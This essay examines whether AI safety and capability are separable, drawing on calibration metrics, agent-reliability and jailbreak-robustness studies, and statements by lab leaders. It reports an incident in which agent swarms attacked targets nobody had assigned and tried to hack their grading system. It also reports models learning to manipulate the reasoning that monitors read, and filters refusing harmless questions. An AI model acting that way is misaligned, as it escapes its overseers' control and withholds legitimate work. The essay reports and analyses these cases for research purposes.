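Suppose one model gets 60% of its answers right and always reports 60% confidence. Its calibration term is zero and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, so its Brier score is 0.24. Another model gets 95% right and always reports 85% confidence. Its calibration term is 0.10², or 0.01, and its refinement term is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Its Brier score is therefore about 0.058, less than a quarter of the first model's, even though it is worse calibrated.

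The same thing happened with real models. Ren and colleagues compared language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with the Brier score but only a 20.1% correlation with RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A company that reported its Brier scores could therefore claim better calibration whenever its models became more accurate.

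The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy then stays about the same. Ren and colleagues also found that chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training seems to have made the models' confidence less trustworthy.

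### What a correlation across models can't show

These correlations describe models available in early 2024, and some are imprecise. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −63% to +8% for the −31.4% correlation on human jailbreaks, which includes zero, and about 63% to 91% for ANLI. The real uncertainty is larger because the approximation treats the models as independent, but eight of the 26 came from one family, Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

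Developers also put different amounts of effort into safety. Suppose a cautious developer has three models that resist 60%, 70% and 80% of jailbreaks, rising with capability. A careless developer has three models, all more capable than these, that resist 30%, 40% and 50%, also rising with capability. The correlation between capability and robustness is perfect within each developer's models, but −54% across all six, because the careless developer happens to have the more capable models.

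Later work suggests that such differences matter. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that correlations with capability within individual developers vary in sign and average near zero, at −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores had different safety scores depending on who made them. The overall correlation for misalignment was −0.44 among the first 21 models, +0.07 among 19 newer ones and −0.16 when the researchers pooled them. The interval around the pooled figure still includes −0.44, so the relationship may not have changed.

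In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), the correlation between accuracy and safety depended heavily on whether differences between models and between languages were included. The study tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. But both also varied by language; attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English, for example, and 48.3% in Spanish. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03, so a model that was unusually accurate in a language, relative to those averages, was no safer in it. This calculation also removes the differences between strong and weak models, so it doesn't show whether stronger models are safer overall.

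*PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to act unsafely as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models rated highest and most inclined to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also rated highly but was much less inclined to act unsafely.

A correlation across models also doesn't show what a particular technique does. For example, Ren and colleagues ran the gradient attack on adversarially trained image classifiers, many of which differed mainly in how strongly they had been trained against attacks. Fifteen were versions of one network, ResNet-50, with different perturbation budgets. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the −41.8% correlation probably reflects that loss more than any tendency of better classifiers to be fragile. The 97.9% correlation for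 ImageNet-A came from a different set of models with ordinary training.

Safeguards outside the model can make a system more robust without changing the model's capability, as Anthropic's classifiers did when they stopped most jailbreak attempts. Ren and colleagues tested models that anyone could download, so their correlations are weak evidence about a commercial chatbot with filters around it.

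Ren and colleagues also left out anomaly detection, which includes most work on OOD detection, because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks. Researchers in that field usually compare detectors on the same underlying model, so a better model can't make a detector look better. Ren and colleagues doubted this practice would last once a benchmark became popular. Early tests of robustness to blur and noise had also corrected for ordinary accuracy, but later papers often did not. For natural distribution shifts, the near-straight lines that Miller and colleagues plotted in 2021 are better evidence that robustness follows capability.

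*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the study, advises researchers to concentrate on problems that larger models don't solve. This is sensible advice, but a correlation from one year may not reliably identify those problems. Ren and colleagues wanted developers to recalculate the correlations as training methods changed.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

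Two agents with the same accuracy can also differ in consistency. Suppose each completes 80 out of 100 tasks on average. Agent A always completes the same 80 and fails the other 20, while Agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five runs | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Tasks completed in all five runs | 80% | 33% |

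The last figure is 0.8 to the fifth power. For unattended work, most companies would prefer Agent A, because engineers can find out which tasks it fails and give those to a person, whereas Agent B might fail on any task.

Agent B is easier to improve if its answers are simple to compare. If it does every task five times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 94% of the time, while Agent A will still be right 80% of the time with the same method. Reliability engineers routinely use this kind of redundancy. But it costs five times as much, and it doesn't work for actions the agent should take only once, such as issuing a refund.

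Rabanser, Kapoor and four colleagues built their measurements around such differences. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they defined their four dimensions as follows:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
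- Predictability is whether its confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm this does.

For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its runs, outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, Agent A would score 1 and Agent B would score 0.36. The preprint's formula mistakenly gave a task a score of 0 unless every run had the same outcome, and readers pointed this out.

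Robustness is a ratio:

*R* = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

The robustness score is an agent's accuracy with reworded instructions divided by its normal accuracy, so an agent does not look robust merely because it is capable. An agent that completes 80 tasks normally and 72 with reworded instructions scores 0.9, as does one that goes from 20 tasks to 18. Rabanser and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, so their score is closer to a measure of how well an agent copes with distribution shift.

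### Small gains beside large ones

The preprint covered 14 models. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with airline customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times.

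The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety separate because averaging it with the other scores could hide a rare disaster. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard, lists the results from the corrected formula.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
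|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Most robust | 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The most accurate agent scored nearly five times as high on accuracy as the least accurate, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models before them.

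The difference in scale slightly exaggerates the contrast. Even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 on robustness, so later agents had little room to improve. Most agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats. Scores varied more when the instructions were reworded, from 0.76 to 0.96, and the agent that scored 0.96 completed only half its tasks.

More capable agents weren't always more consistent either. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers thought larger models might vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one that completed 66.5% of its tasks scored 0.69.

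Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference in overall reliability between the least accurate agent and the most reliable one. It rose by 0.41, while consistency rose by 0.10 and robustness by 0.02. But Rabanser and colleagues measured predictability with the Brier score, inverted so that higher is better, which Ren and colleagues had found to track accuracy almost perfectly. Much of the small gain in reliability may therefore reflect the gain in accuracy.

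The most accurate agent scored 0.81 for predictability. An agent with 80% accuracy that reported 80% confidence on every task would score higher, at 0.84, even though its confidence would not indicate which tasks it would fail. The tracker also reports discrimination, the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it completed than about one it failed. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, and guessing would score 0.5, so its confidence would have given users little help in deciding which results to check.

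Rabanser and colleagues defended measuring reliability separately against the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agreed that an agent with perfect accuracy would be perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Agents A and B do.

Their measurements had some problems. Agents could find GAIA's answers in a stored file or on websites that copy the benchmark, so the team had to block both. Wrong answer keys in τ-bench had made some agents look overconfident, because correct answers they were sure of were marked wrong. The researchers also tested only one way of connecting each model to its tools on each benchmark, and other ways might have given different results.

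### Easy questions, sixteen times

Newer models come closer to perfect accuracy on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in groups of four. The questions in each group require the same skill but differ in details such as names, wording or the layout of a picture.

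They ran every question six times and used these runs to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but got 16 in a row on an average of only 86% of the groups.

Small differences in accuracy became much larger when models were scored on complete groups of answers. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on complete groups.

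GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If it had made its mistakes at random, it would have completed about 70% of the groups, but it completed 92.4%. Like Agent A, it nearly always gets a question either right every time or wrong every time. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of four correct answers was 97.5%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model in the study, those chances were 83.6% and 52.6%, which makes it closer to Agent B.

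On these questions, consistency improved greatly with capability. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7% of the groups, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1. Rabanser and colleagues found much less improvement, but they tested older models on longer, harder tasks, where an agent has more opportunities to go wrong. A model that is right nearly every time must also be consistent.

More computation also improved consistency. With more time to reason, Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of the groups, up from 63.1%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 67.6%, up from 35.3%. The extra time helped most on mathematical and algorithmic questions, where Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On questions about images, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers.

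Different models tended to fail on the same questions. Given four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version and made few mistakes on the other three. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's would therefore catch fewer mistakes than if the two failed independently.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the 86% doesn't describe ordinary use. Most of the models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, which makes the comparison between models fairer. Human testers, working without calculators or other tools, got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. The researchers didn't ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how people would do on 16 attempts in a row.

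### Correct answers and refusals

One can also apply Ren and colleagues' last step to the scores in the two later studies, using accuracy on the same tasks instead of general capability.

| Measure | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions (ANLI) | 26 chat models | 0.82 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, three tests | 26 chat models | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Predictability | 15 agents | 0.90 |
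| Consistency | 15 agents | 0.57 |
| Robustness to faults, formats and wording | 15 agents | 0.50 |
| 16 correct answers in a row | 18 models | Over 0.99 |

The figures for agents are rough because there were only 15 agents, and the last figure is high partly because Kelly and colleagues calculated both scores from the same answers. Still, robustness and reliability mostly improve with capability when success means getting the right answer, whether the question is difficult, reworded or repeated, but they don't dependably improve when success means refusing.

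Among the 15 agents, overall reliability had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with accuracy, so more accurate agents were usually more reliable. But rank correlation compares only the order of the agents, so it can be high even when reliability improves little. Rabanser and colleagues were right that reliability rose much less than accuracy. A company that needs a very reliable agent could wait a long time for gains in accuracy to provide one.

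Protection against misuse can also make a model less reliable for legitimate users. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, a safety filter or similar block stopped Claude Opus 5.5 from answering in 1.6% of attempts, although every question was harmless. Without these refusals, it would have completed 67.4% of the groups instead of 63.0%. Anthropic's newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, refused in only 0.6% of attempts, so developers can reduce the problem. A customer who wants the mugs in a picture counted would call each refusal a failure, but the team responsible for the filter may accept a few to stop dangerous answers.

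## The argument that safety and capability cannot be separated

Some people conclude from this history that safety work is capability work under another name. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Adversarial robustness, distribution shift and safe exploration were safety problems.
2. Solving them, even partly, made products more useful.
3. Companies therefore adopted the solutions.
4. So safety work is capability work.

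Researchers presented robustness, distribution shift and safe exploration as safety problems, and companies adopted some of the solutions because they improved products. Companies mostly ignored others, such as adversarial training for images. Even if they had adopted every solution, that wouldn't show that safety and capability are inseparable. A product can become more useful without becoming more capable, just as better brakes make a car more useful without making its engine more powerful.

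"Safety work is capability work" can also mean at least four different things:

- Safety and capability are the same property.
- They are different properties, but they rise together.
- A product needs both.
- The same research improves both.

People often give evidence for one of these claims and then assert another.

### What people at the laboratories say

In an interview at the TED conference in April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to calling safety and capability the same property. He said they were "increasingly becoming one dimensional", according to The Singju Post's transcript. His reason was that "a good product is a safe product", since nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account or delete their data. This supports only the weaker claim that an agent needs to be both safe and capable.

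OpenAI had been more cautious a month earlier. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it wanted to learn how to optimise safety and capability "under a unified objective", and proposed using computing power directly to improve robustness and reliability. It also admitted that it did not yet fully understand how safety and capability are related, and that safety is harder to measure than skill at mathematics.

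By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Altman was describing the relationship between safety and capability differently. He told Axios (2026) that OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If a company has to wait for safety to catch up with capability, the two can't be the same property. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

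OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company's progress on alignment and monitoring had been "very intertwined with general AI progress". He also warned that alignment might not improve fast enough to keep up with intelligence. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* points to past and present research that advanced both capabilities and alignment, and objects to the common view that they conflict.

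In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, also treats safety progress and restraint on capability as separate factors. Both proposals make sense only if a developer can advance safety while holding capability back.

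### Where safety and capability coincide

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) describes robustness as the classic example of work that is hard to classify. If noise reliably breaks a system, that is both a safety problem and a capability problem. A speech recogniser that works only in a quiet room is less capable than one that also works on a busy hospital ward, and it is also less safe if doctors use it to dictate prescriptions. An engineer who adds noisy recordings to the training data improves both safety and capability, so there is little point in asking which of the two the work belongs to.

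A driverless car is an even better example because its whole purpose is to drive without hitting anything, including in rain, around roadworks and past broken traffic lights. A car that could do this only in sunshine would be a poor taxi, and a sensible regulator would not let it carry passengers in a storm, so a company that wants to sell rides has to make the car robust.

A company that needs robustness won't necessarily achieve it. Hendrycks pointed out in a 2022 post that Tesla had petabytes of driving data and still hadn't solved the problem.

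The speech recogniser and the car both have harmless tasks and do harm by performing them badly, so improving their performance makes them safer. The argument does not hold when a system does harm by succeeding at a task it should not have been assigned, or by pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

### Changing one without the other

Safety and capability are different properties, because engineers have improved safety without improving capability on all three problems. When Mądry and colleagues trained their network against attacks, it became more robust but made more mistakes on ordinary pictures. A hospital that adds drift monitoring to its infection model becomes safer without making the model better at diagnosis. Replit could make its coding agent safer by restricting its permissions, without changing the model.

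The hospital and Replit examples also show why a single score for a model can't measure safety. Capability depends mostly on the model, while safety also depends on where people use it, what it can access, and who monitors it.

### More capable and more dangerous

The evidence that safety and capability rise together is strongest for distribution shift, since image classifiers that are more accurate on photographs like their training data are usually more accurate on unfamiliar ones too. The more capable chat models of early 2024 resisted jailbreaks slightly less often, which makes adversarial robustness the weakest case for the claim.

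For agents that act on real systems, the effect can go either way. A more capable agent should delete fewer databases by accident, but people will also trust it with more important databases. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, measure reliability by counting the nines in a success rate *p*:

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A success rate of 99.9% has three nines, and 99.99% has four. Suppose an old agent makes a destructive mistake in one task out of 1,000, and a new one in one out of 10,000, a gain of one nine. If the owner then lets the new agent work on systems where a mistake does 50 times as much damage, the expected damage per task is five times higher than before.

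Misuse makes the problem worse. Ren and colleagues write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could do more harm if someone uses them maliciously. A more reliable agent would also be more useful to a criminal trying to break into a company's network.

A capable agent with the wrong goal can be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. According to Amodei, a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack into the system that graded their work. He believed that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic damage. Companies want agents to be persistent and to work well together, and here those traits made the attack more effective.

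Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Pachocki makes a related distinction between goal alignment, whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked, and value alignment, whether it acts reasonably when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. He calls work on goal alignment extremely relevant in practice, but when he talks about the long-term importance of alignment research, he means value alignment. Customers notice a failure of goal alignment immediately, but a failure of value alignment may appear only in an unusual situation.

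### What safety costs a product

Altman's claim that a product needs both safety and capability holds up well. An agent that reads email has to resist injected instructions, a diagnostic model has to work on the hospital's actual patients, and a cooling controller must not overheat the servers while it experiments. But needing both does not make them the same thing, just as a car needs both an engine and brakes, which are separate parts.

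Developers who need both safety and capability also have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. AI researchers sometimes call this sacrifice the alignment tax. Anthropic's classifiers required more computing power and caused wrongful refusals, and the limits on Google's cooling system reduced its energy savings. If the hospital sends all its older patients to a doctor, the infection model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, but the model then diagnoses only 40% of the patients.

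The tax can fall, as it did when Anthropic replaced its classifiers with ones that use much less compute. This weakens the case for a permanent conflict between safety and capability. It doesn't show that they are the same, since a team had to work specifically on reducing the compute the classifiers use.

Users can also want fewer safeguards. Altman said in an interview that a good product is a safe product. In the same interview, he said OpenAI had relaxed its image generator's restrictions on offensive content because users disliked them (The Singju Post), and that the company couldn't point to any real-world harm the old restrictions had prevented. He may have been right about those restrictions, but users who dislike a filter can't be relied on to defend the people it protects.

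Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the safer choice is not always better for business.

### Research that serves both

Some research does improve both safety and capability. More varied training data made image classifiers more capable and more robust to distribution shift. In Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, better predictions helped save energy and keep temperatures within limits. But the controller's fallback to the conventional system improved only its safety.

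In the 2022 post, Hendrycks asks whether general progress in capability helps to solve each safety problem and, separately, whether solving the problem makes models more capable. The answers for robustness and monitoring were quite different.

| Problem | Does general capability help? | Does the research add capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness, images | Barely | No, it usually reduces accuracy |
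| Adversarial robustness, text | Barely | Not much with automated attacks, but apparently yes with examples people write |
| OOD detection | Somewhat | Very little, since most methods leave the model unchanged |
| Calibration | Often | No, many methods leave accuracy unchanged |

These are one post's judgements from before ChatGPT, and the answers may have changed. But they show that safety can depend on capability without the reverse being true. For instance, better models may help with calibration, even though calibration methods don't make models better.

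Pachocki gives two newer examples of research that served both safety and capability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This method was key to the first AI assistants. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This monitoring became possible only when companies built models that reason this way.

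The second example also counts against the claim. Like Lindsey at Anthropic, Pachocki reports that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. They are also getting better at manipulating the reasoning they do write down, and OpenAI can rely less and less on reading it. Advances in capability made this method of monitoring possible and are now making it less reliable.

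Research that helps with today's safety problems may also do little for the problem of controlling systems much more capable than people. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates the share of AI research that is relevant to this long-term problem as

(*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*)

Here *C* is the share of research on capability, and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *CS* is the fraction of capability work that also helps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

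Suppose 90% of research is on capability and 10% is on short-term safety. Suppose also that a tenth of capability work helps with short-term safety, and a tenth of all work that helps with short-term safety is relevant to long-term safety. Then 1.9% of all research is relevant to long-term safety, with 0.9% coming from capability work and 1% from short-term safety work. If all capability work helped with short-term safety, the total would rise only to 10%, because nine tenths of the work that helps with short-term safety would still be irrelevant to long-term safety. Evidence that robustness and capability overlap today therefore leaves open how much of that work is relevant to long-term safety.

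The post's estimates are very uncertain. It discounts academic work by 80% compared with work aimed directly at the long-term problem. One reader replied that this discount was probably too small, because alignment requires focused attention and people with other goals would not help much with its core difficulties.

### The balance between safety and capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed dealing with the overlap by judging safety work on whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. A researcher would measure how much a method improves both a safety metric, such as a detector's AUROC, and general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect.

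They don't consider capability bad in itself. More intelligence can make a model safer or more dangerous, and many other people are already working to increase it. A safety researcher should therefore try to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and its OOD detector has an AUROC of 85%. Among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy usually comes with another half point of AUROC. A new detector that reaches 90% on the same classifier beats that trend by five points. A larger classifier with 86% accuracy and an AUROC of 88% only matches the trend, because six more points of accuracy would normally bring three more points of AUROC. A company could still truthfully advertise the larger classifier as better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

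Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similar comparison with real ImageNet models. More accurate models tended to be better at detecting anomalies, but researchers could also improve detection by means other than raising accuracy.

They also call the balance a ratio, which is hard to calculate because the two scores have no common unit. Suppose another method raises accuracy from 80% to 86% and AUROC from 85% to 90%. Accuracy has risen by 7.5% of its old value and AUROC by 5.9%, so capability seems to have gained more. But the shortfall from a perfect score has shrunk by 30% for accuracy and 33% for AUROC, so one could equally say that safety gained more. Comparing the method with the trend avoids this problem, but requires enough models to establish the trend.

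A good balance between safety and capability gains may not be enough if time is short. Suppose a safety problem will take ten more years to solve, because each step depends on the one before, and dangerous AI is 11 years away. A new method looks excellent on benchmarks because it speeds up many other kinds of safety work, but it saves only one year on this problem and brings dangerous AI three years closer. The solution would then arrive a year after dangerous AI instead of a year before it.

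### Judging research before doing it

Researchers can measure how a method affects the balance between safety and capability only after they have built it, but they and their funders have to choose projects beforehand. Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, found it difficult to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability.

There were often plausible arguments for classing the same work as either safety or capability research. For example, training models to follow human preferences could be called safety research because a powerful AI might misunderstand what people want, or capability research because people prefer cleverer assistants. Ren and colleagues checked two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, and found that scores on both correlated strongly with capability.

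Reinforcement learning from human feedback illustrates the difficulty. Pachocki counts it as progress on alignment, while Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training on users' preferences can amount to making models more intelligent. Both descriptions can be accurate. The method also helped make chatbots popular products, which attracted more money to AI. This was one of its largest effects, and even careful benchmark measurements would not have shown it.

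Some researchers go further and argue that safety work requires progress in capability. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety work at Anthropic, says this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that ordinary capability work can make current models more helpful with alignment research.

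Hendrycks and Mazeika had answered a similar objection in 2022, writing that safety researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could let the rest of the field improve capabilities, then use the results. This is a good answer for a university group that can download a capable model, but it is less convincing for a company's safety team if the behaviour it wants to study appears only in the company's newest models. Even then, needing capable models doesn't make safety research the same as capability research.

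### What companies will pay for

A safety property is technically separable if someone can improve it without improving general capability. It is in commercial demand if someone will pay for it. In the argument from adoption, demand counts as evidence that a property can't be separated from capability, but demand and separability vary independently.

| Property | Does it come with general capability? | Do companies pay for it? |
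|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new kinds of photograph | Usually | Yes, as part of a better model |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Not in the 2024 data | Yes |
| Warnings of drift | No, a separate system provides them | Yes |
| Resistance to imperceptible changes to images | No | Hardly |

Resistance to jailbreaks is the clearest counterexample. It didn't rise with capability among the models of early 2024, yet developers now pay for classifiers, red teams and bug bounties to achieve it. They probably pay partly because larger models didn't become resistant by themselves. If they had, Anthropic would have had much less reason to build separate classifiers. Newer models may follow a different pattern, but this case shows that companies will adopt a property that doesn't improve with capability.

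Spending on a property doesn't prove that it is separable from capability, because companies also spend heavily on capability itself. Testing this requires changing the safeguard and measuring whether the model's general capability changes too.

The way companies organise their work gives some further evidence. *Defining alignment research* compares alignment with computer security. Secure software requires different skills from ordinary software engineering, and companies rarely produce it unless security is some team's main priority. The essay also describes pressure to give up worst-case performance for better average performance. An average customer would notice a slightly better assistant in daily use, but might never have encountered the rare failure that a safety team spent a year preventing.

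In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The move would achieve little if both groups were already doing the same work.

A company may also protect a safety property even if that makes its product less appealing. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the model's written reasoning from users, many of whom would probably have liked to read it. Pachocki says the main purpose was to avoid pressure to train that reasoning directly, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from using the reasoning to train their own models, but he says this was secondary.

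## The argument that the market would have solved these problems anyway

If companies pay for jailbreak defences and drift monitoring because their products need them, perhaps they would have developed both without help from safety researchers. The researchers could then have spent the past decade on problems with no commercial value. Critch made an early version of this argument in the same 2020 essay in which he urged researchers to prepare for future rules.

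### Critch's scores

Critch was writing for researchers who wanted to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, a goal he called existential safety. He scored ten research areas out of 10 on how much new work would help with that goal, how much a researcher would learn from the area, and how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Six of the areas show the range:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
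|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Theory of agents | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

By OOD robustness he meant avoiding the risks that arise when a system's environment changes, or distribution shift. He scored its helpfulness so low partly because he thought progress would mostly help companies deploy more AI faster. The other reason was that people in the field seldom thought hard about society or human values, which he believed left them blind to the consequences of the technology they were helping to build. He made an exception for Tom Dietterich, who had written in 2018 about making human organisations robust along with their AI systems, but that paper had only eight citations.

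Critch's neglect scores depend on a commercial argument. Technology companies can't sell AI products that fail when conditions change, so they have a strong incentive to work on robustness. Critch wrote that "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it" that the area was unlikely ever to become neglected. He conceded that robustness in reinforcement learning had been somewhat neglected, though less in 2020 than in 2015, and he gave AI safety part of the credit for the change.

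In *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a Future of Life Institute podcast from the same year, the interviewer concluded that if we know which safety problems industry will solve naturally, we can look for other ways to solve the rest.

Critch called his scores entirely subjective and said he had given almost no weight to other researchers' opinions. He also defined neglect unusually, as how far technical progress falls short of what is needed, so a fashionable subject can still be neglected. By this definition, the fall from 5 to 3 means researchers made progress on robustness, but it doesn't show who paid for that progress or why.

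The argument also covers less than people sometimes claim. It applies to changing environments, where customers notice failures, but not to imperceptible changes to images, which researchers studied for years while companies showed almost no interest.

### Two models of release

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 problem list, questioned Critch's first reason. He wrote that Critch seemed to assume that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a fixed level. Critch replied that this was more or less his view.

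Suppose a product fails on 8% of tasks, engineers halve the failure rate every year, and the company will release it once the rate reaches 1%. That takes three years. If robustness research provides one extra halving at the start, the product begins at 4% and reaches 1% in two years. The released product fails on 1% of tasks in both cases, so the research has only brought the release forward by a year.

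Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases its product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. Both scores start at zero and rise by one point a year, so it releases the product in year 5 with a score of 5 for each. If research adds two points to reliability, the total reaches 10 in year 4, with 6 for reliability and 4 for speed. The release again comes a year earlier, but the product is more reliable and slower.

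| | Release without the research | Release with the research |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reliability | Year 3, 1% failures | Year 2, 1% failures |
| Reliability plus speed | Year 5, reliability 5 | Year 4, reliability 6 |

Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only factor. He didn't think robustness research contributed much directly to humanity's long-term future, but he was not telling people to fear that it might bring powerful AI sooner.

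Neither of them offered data, but one could test the two models by comparing products released before and after a new technique makes reliability easier to achieve. If companies release products at a fixed level of reliability, products that use the technique should come out sooner, with about the same failure rate at launch. If companies trade reliability against other qualities, the failure rate at launch should fall. The test would also need similar products that couldn't use the technique, because companies improve their products for many other reasons.

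The evidence from these cases is mixed. Anthropic's pause on releases looks like a threshold, since better misuse classifiers would end it sooner. But the company requires more of its classifiers as its models become more capable, so the threshold rises. Google accepted smaller energy savings in return for a narrower, safer operating range in its data centres, which is closer to Christiano's model. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had become much more accurate in two years but only slightly more reliable. Critch's model predicts something like this, but a simpler explanation is that reliability is hard to improve.

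### When an earlier release does harm

An earlier release may benefit customers, but it does harm if the product has another serious problem that the company's threshold doesn't cover. In the first example, the robustness work would cut the time researchers have to find and solve that problem from three years to two.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) extended this reasoning to safety research as a whole. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is too obscure for them to notice. Leaders are unlikely to allow a system into use while a legible problem remains unsolved, so solving that problem removes a reason to wait and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on very legible problems has little value for preventing extinction and may be harmful. Dai also argued that making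 an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

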